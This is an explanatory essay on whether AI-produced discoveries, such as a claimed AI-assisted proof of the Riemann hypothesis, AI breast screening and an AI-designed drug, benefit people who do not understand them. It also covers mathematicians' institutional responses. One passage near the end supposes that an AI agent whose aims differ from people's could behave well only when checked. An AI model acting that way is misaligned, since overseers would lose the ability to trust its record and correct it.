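Even if machines explain well, people might stop learning from them. Jun-Yong Park, a mathematician at the University of Sydney, worries mainly about the loss of skill. In *The Wandering Must Continue*, Park (2026) writes that training a mathematician takes ten to fifteen years, mostly through a kind of apprenticeship, so a country that loses its mathematicians can't replace them when it needs them. Park fears that administrators will see machines finding and checking proofs and conclude that they no longer need to pay anyone to understand the proofs. Departments can already be vulnerable for other reasons. In 2023 West Virginia University voted to end its master's and doctoral programmes in mathematics to close a budget deficit.

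Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* connects the worry to "cognitive offloading", in which people lose a mental skill because a tool does the work for them. The mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin illustrates the worry by saying that being dropped on the summit of Mount Everest is not the same as climbing it. The article also cites a 2011 study by Betsy Sparrow and colleagues, who found that people had come to use search engines as a kind of external memory. That is weak evidence about mathematics, since remembering a fact is very different from following a proof.

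The more immediate danger may be that people lose the motive to do mathematics. Bessis quotes Patrick Massot, an expert on formal proofs, who expects AI companies to turn the field into a "giant radioactive wasteland" and advises young people to choose less shiny projects. People once left foliations, Thurston's field, for a similar reason.

Professional Go players, however, kept studying and improved after machines surpassed them. They still had human opponents to beat and tournaments to win. Mathematicians have mostly competed to be the first to prove something, and machines can prove it before any of them do. Whether mathematicians keep working to understand results will therefore depend a lot on what their institutions reward.

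Tao wants the profession to give less credit for being first and more for exposition, refereeing and canonicalization. Park proposes "comprehension residencies", paid positions in which mathematicians would reconstruct and simplify major machine proofs, and would have to deliver an explanation instead of a publication. Doğan says mathematicians share the blame for the present incentives, because their departments count papers and judge young researchers by publication lists. It would therefore be strange to object that machines have become very good at producing what the profession has always rewarded.

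### How institutions have responded

The first broad response was the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026). It grew out of a conference in Leiden in September 2025, and a working group of 16 people published it the following June. The declaration recommends that authors disclose which tools they used, take full responsibility for correctness and make an effort to credit earlier work. It also recommends that results still go through peer review, since a company's press release or blog post can't replace it.

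The working group suggests that publishers and professional bodies might require human descriptions of the central arguments that automated tools produce. This requirement would be similar to Tao's rule but weaker, because an author could perhaps describe the main argument without being able to give an expert-level talk on it.

The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The European Mathematical Society (2026) was more cautious in a statement of the same title. Its executive committee called the questions important and timely but noted that mathematicians, including its own members, hold a wide range of views. The declaration does not bind AI companies. The working group acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognized role in corporate decisions and can only call on their industrial partners to meet the standards they expect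 of colleagues.

The second response was a joint letter that 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, published on September 11, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) quotes its central claim, that "Solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. The medallists argued that AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks, so their goals are "severely misaligned" with those of mathematicians. Infobae's *Matemáticos destacados firman carta que acusa a las empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the letter also accuses companies of announcing solutions too hastily to isolate the new methods or cite earlier work properly. It adds that without people willing to integrate the ideas, mathematicians could lose the human chain through which they pass on their knowledge.

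More than 7,200 people had signed the letter by September 16. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, declined to sign and published *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), which also appeared on Tao's blog. Doğan agreed with the medallists that understanding is the point of mathematics but thought they had wasted an opportunity. He argued that nobody should be surprised that companies have commercial goals, and that 25 Fields medallists could have pressed universities and journals to change what they reward.

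The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. Under rules it adopted in 2018, it considers a solution only if a suitable outlet published it at least two years ago and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. The institute moved slowly even before AI. It awarded the prize for the Poincaré conjecture in 2010, more than seven years after Grigori Perelman posted the first part of his proof online. In between, other mathematicians wrote out the argument in detail.

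International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute hasn't decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance" and said that understanding it would take time. He added that the institute had written its rules before AI could do such work. No journal had published a complete, readable account of the proof by early December 2026, so unless the rules change, the institute can't make an award before December 2028.

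The institute will also have to decide what "generally accept" means for a proof like this one. Lean's users declared full confidence in the theorem within a day. If acceptance means Tao's fourth stage, in which mathematicians digest the proof and use its ideas in their own work, it could easily take longer than two years.

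## Benefits that reach people who do not understand the discovery

People can use the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem before mathematicians understand its proof. The communication argument's first premise is that a discovery benefits people only if it reaches them, and here only the theorem's one-line statement has to reach them. Hindustan Times notes that large parts of number theory and some results in computing depend on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge's files also prove. A test for prime numbers is an example of a result that gains from the proof.

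### A theorem used as a bare fact

Encryption software often needs large primes, but nobody can try every possible divisor of a 100-digit number. In the mid-1970s Gary Miller found a much faster test. It uses two facts about an odd prime n and a whole number a, called the base, that n doesn't divide:

- Dividing aⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves remainder 1.
- If x² leaves remainder 1, then x leaves remainder 1 or n − 1. This is because n divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1), and a prime that divides a product divides one of its factors.

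The test looks for a violation of these facts:

1. Halve n − 1 until the result, d, is odd.
2. Choose a base a and find the remainder of aᵈ. If it is 1 or n − 1, n passes for this base.
3. Otherwise keep squaring, but stop before reaching aⁿ⁻¹. If the remainder n − 1 turns up, n passes. If it doesn't, n is not prime.

For n = 91, half of 90 is 45, which is odd, so the test checks only the 45th power of the base. With base 3, the remainder of 3⁴⁵ on division by 91 is 27. This is neither 1 nor 90, so 91 fails, although 27² = 729 = 8 × 91 + 1 leaves remainder 1. With base 9, the remainder of 9⁴⁵ is 1, so 91 passes even though it is 7 × 13.

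At most a quarter of the bases mislead in this way, so programs usually choose bases at random. A composite number has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing 20 of them. To remove that doubt, a program could try every base up to a limit by which any composite number n must fail. Bach proved in *Explicit bounds for primality testing and related problems* (1990) that 2(ln n)² is such a limit if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true.

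The generalized hypothesis concerns Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are spread among different remainders. For a composite n, all the misleading bases belong to a set that leaves out some bases but contains the product of any two of its members. If every small prime were in the set, so would every number built from those primes. The hypothesis implies that primes are spread too evenly for the set to contain every prime up to Bach's limit.

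For n near 10¹⁰⁰, ln n is about 230, so the limit is about 106,000. Lenstra (1979) showed in *Miller's primality test* that a program needs to try only the prime bases. There are about 10,100 primes below the limit. A result in Lamzouri, Li and Soundararajan (2013), *Conditional bounds for the least quadratic non-residue and related problems*, halves the limit for numbers without small prime factors, which leaves about 5,400 bases.

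PrimePages' *Miller's test* describes this as a powerful test that a proof of the hypothesis would provide. In their statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certify only the original Riemann hypothesis, but Sutherland also checked the version for all Dirichlet L-functions, which is enough for Miller's test. A programmer can now rely on the test completely without knowing what a theta lift is.

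The practical gain is small, because a fast test that needs no unproved assumption has existed since 2002. *PRIMES is in P* (Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena, 2004) describes the test and proves that it works, mostly with simple algebra. Doubling the number of digits makes the improved version about 64 times slower and Miller's test about 16 times slower. Most software uses neither, because testing 20 random bases takes about a five-hundredth of the work of testing 10,100. Proving the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't endanger encryption either, as far as anyone knows. In *Practical consequences of RH ?*, a student asked Bill (2018) whether to take credit cards off Amazon once somebody had solved the hypothesis. Bill replied that nobody knows how to get from the hypothesis to a fast way of factoring large numbers, and that there probably isn't one.

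Number theorists gain more. The Gaussian integers belong to a family of number systems, each built from the square root of a negative number, and mathematicians since Gauss have wanted complete lists of the systems with a given class number. Mark Watkins completed the lists up to class number 100 in 2004. Lamzouri and colleagues showed that, if the generalized hypothesis is true, every system with a discriminant (a measure of its size) beyond 10¹¹ has a class number above 9,053. Other researchers had already calculated the class numbers of all the smaller systems, so under the same hypothesis the lists are now complete up to 9,053.

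People who use a theorem this way still have to know exactly what was proved. For example, Emil Artin's conjecture implies that for infinitely many primes p, the decimal expansion of 1/p repeats only after p − 1 digits, as 1/7 = 0.142857… does. Christopher Hooley proved the conjecture in 1967 assuming a generalized Riemann hypothesis for larger number systems, which Alpöge's theorem doesn't cover. Someone who had read only the headline might wrongly treat Hooley's theorem as unconditional too.

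### Treatments and tools that work before anyone knows why

Medicine has relied on unexplained discoveries for much longer. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane did not show until 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and swelling. John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania, and researchers still disagree about how it does so.

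An explanation can even mislead. After a heart attack, patients with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats, so doctors had a good reason to prescribe them. But in a trial published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. An unexplained drug that has done well in a good trial may be a safer choice than a well-explained one that nobody has tested.

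The same kind of evidence works for AI. In a Swedish trial that Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without, with no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. The trial hasn't shown whether fewer women die. Still, a woman whose cancer was caught early this way gained something without knowing how the software recognises a tumour, and her radiologist may not have known either.

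AI can also propose the treatment itself. Insilico Medicine used it to choose a protein to block in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks that protein. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial was small and mainly about safety, so the drug may still fail. But doctors can test whether it works without understanding why the software proposed it. To make it, a chemist needs only its structure, which fits in a line or two of text however long the search took.

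Engineers can often test a discovery faster still. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. The engineers preferred it to a neural network partly because they could read the code, which makes it easier to debug and predict. Understanding the rule therefore helped the people running the system, although they could measure its benefit without understanding it.

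### Who needs to understand what

A single discovery can require different kinds of understanding from different people.

| What a person must grasp | Who needs to | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | People who receive the benefit | A woman at a breast screening, a customer of a data centre |
| How to use it | People who apply it | A doctor who prescribes lithium, a programmer who uses Miller's test |
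| How to test it | People who decide whether to rely on it | The researchers who ran the rentosertib trial, the mathematicians who checked the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis |
| Why it works or is true | People who adapt it or build on it | A chemist who designs a better drug, a mathematician who wants to reuse theta lifts |

So the first premise is plausible only as the weaker claim that somebody has to know how to use a discovery and how to tell whether it works. This often takes little knowledge of the discovery itself.

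Tests have limits, however. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 3,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that no case will occur in a trial that gives it to 3,000 people. Someone who understood how the drug works might know where to look for the harm. Other harms take decades to appear, and some proposals, such as a new constitution or a change to the whole planet's climate, have no comparison group.

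### Where understanding is hard to replace

A test also shows only that something worked under the conditions tested, and people who don't know why it worked may not notice when those conditions change. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave six pairs of sailors with scurvy six different remedies, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered best. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice routinely in 1795, and scurvy became rare. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes, which were just as sour, and many people thought the acid prevented scurvy.

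Lime juice contains much less vitamin C than lemon juice, and processing and storage destroyed much of that. Because steamships had shortened voyages, hardly anyone noticed until scurvy broke out on long polar expeditions, including a British one in 1875–76. Some doctors then decided that citrus had never been the cure and blamed tainted meat. Chemists identified vitamin C only around 1930. A simple trial of lime juice could have exposed the mistake, but nobody saw a reason to run one.

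*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes software that the company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but outside researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors already suspected. Anyone who knew how a ward works and saw the list of inputs could have spotted the problem.

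Patients can consent to a risky treatment without knowing how it works, provided that somebody can describe what might happen in terms they care about. Those who take lithium should know that too much of it is poisonous and that regular blood tests reduce the danger, but they don't need to know what it does to nerve cells. Suppose, though, that an AI proposed releasing an engineered microbe into the oceans to absorb carbon dioxide, and only the AI could follow the ecology. People could learn what the AI expected to happen, but they would have no way to judge how likely it was to be wrong.

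Choosing goals is similar. A trial can measure how much a painkiller dulls pain and how drowsy it makes people, but not how much drowsiness is worth accepting. To decide that, patients need to understand what each outcome would be like for them, but again they can leave the chemistry to others.

Moral advice is harder to take on trust because there is no agreed outcome to test it against. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat until a friend tells her that eating it is wrong. Eleanor believes the friend without thinking about the reasons. Hills argues that even if the friend is right, Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which matters for acting well. She also couldn't work out what the same reasons imply about eggs or leather. An AI adviser would leave her in the same position unless it could explain its reasons.

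John Danaher raises a similar worry about politics in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He argues that when people can't follow how an algorithm reaches public decisions, those decisions may lack legitimacy, even if they turn out well, because citizens can't properly take part in them or contest them. Someone who cares only about results will reject this argument, but still needs some way to tell which results the algorithm is optimizing for.

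Researchers also need to understand a discovery to ask the next question. Once Vane had shown what aspirin blocks, others could study the enzyme involved, and they found that it has two forms. They then designed drugs such as celecoxib, approved in the United States in 1998, that mainly block one form and are gentler on the stomach. Seventy years of successful aspirin use had not led to such a drug. Mathematicians give the same reason for wanting more than a certified theorem.

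### Whether AI agents could do the judging

AI agents might take over much of this work too. An agent that monitored the navy's supplies could have noticed the switch from lemons to limes and requested a new trial. Agents could watch every hospital for signs that a tool had stopped working, or learn what a patient values and predict what the patient would choose if fully informed. They can also select some of the next research problems, as Insilico's software did when it selected a protein to block. People would then need to know only that the agents were reliable, as they do now with doctors and engineers whose work they can't check.

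The objection is that people would depend on advice they could not judge. Suppose an agent has given good advice in all 1,000 cases that people could check. If those cases were typical, its error rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. But the record is weak evidence about different kinds of cases, and the advice people most need is often about new situations. An agent whose aims differed from people's could also behave well only when they could check.

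A second agent could check the first, but this helps much less if both make the same mistakes. For example, lean4lean was no help against the bug it shared with Lean's official kernel. AI models that learn from similar data could also share errors, and people might not know which ones.

Patients already can't judge most of what their doctors do, so the fair comparison for AI agents is with today's experts. Other doctors can review a case, courts can award damages and statisticians can count deaths, and these checks protect patients. Similar arrangements could work for AI agents whose mistakes eventually show up in results that people can see, such as a cancer that screening missed. They would work much less well for agents that choose goals or give moral advice, because people would have to understand the question themselves to recognise a bad answer.

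### Other limits on benefit

In many fields, a lack of understanding isn't what delays a discovery's benefits. Moderna and its partners at the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their COVID-19 vaccine on January 13, 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus. US regulators authorised the vaccine on December 18. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of the eleven months in between, and a clearer explanation of the design would have saved almost no time.

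Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption, which depends on how fast people and organisations change. In their main historical example, factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until owners reorganised the whole building around electric power, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly as well, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

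In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reply that people are adopting AI much faster than this, including doctors and lawyers who started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. They also expect very capable AI to do much of the work that slows adoption. They seem right about chatbots, which an individual can start using in a minute without anything new being built. But a hospital can't start using a new drug until it has been tested, even if AI speeds up the paperwork.

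Some limits would remain even if adoption were instant. Heninger and Johnson point out that in a chaotic system, better measurements extend forecasts only logarithmically. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only ten days to the forecast, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. A clearer explanation can't change that. Disagreement is another obstacle. Governments have understood the main cause of climate change for decades and still dispute who should pay to stop it.

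Secrecy can also keep an understandable discovery from people. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a method of encryption based on multiplying two large primes. The method fits on a page, but the agency kept it secret until 1997. The public benefited only because Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman independently found essentially the same method in 1977.

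### When comprehension is the tightest limit

Whether understanding matters most depends on how long everything else takes. Suppose a hypothetical new drug needs one year for researchers to understand it well enough to test, eight years of trials, two to set up manufacturing and five for doctors to adopt it. Halving the first stage would cut only six months from the 16-year total. If AI later cut the other three stages to a tenth of their length, the total would fall to two and a half years, and understanding would take up 40 per cent of it.

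In pure mathematics, most of the remaining benefit already depends on how quickly people can learn the ideas, because Lean users certified the Riemann proof in a day and nobody has to manufacture anything. The same is true of moral and political questions, where understanding is part of what people want. In medicine, trials will probably remain a tighter limit than understanding for some time, because a drug's five-year effects take five years to observe, no matter who designed it.

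If trials did become much faster, regulators would have to read the evidence for far more drugs, even if they never tried to learn why each one works. Carter's worry about discoveries that sit unused in a mass of output would then be realistic. The cause would be a shortage of people able to judge trials, and explaining the drugs better would do little to relieve it.
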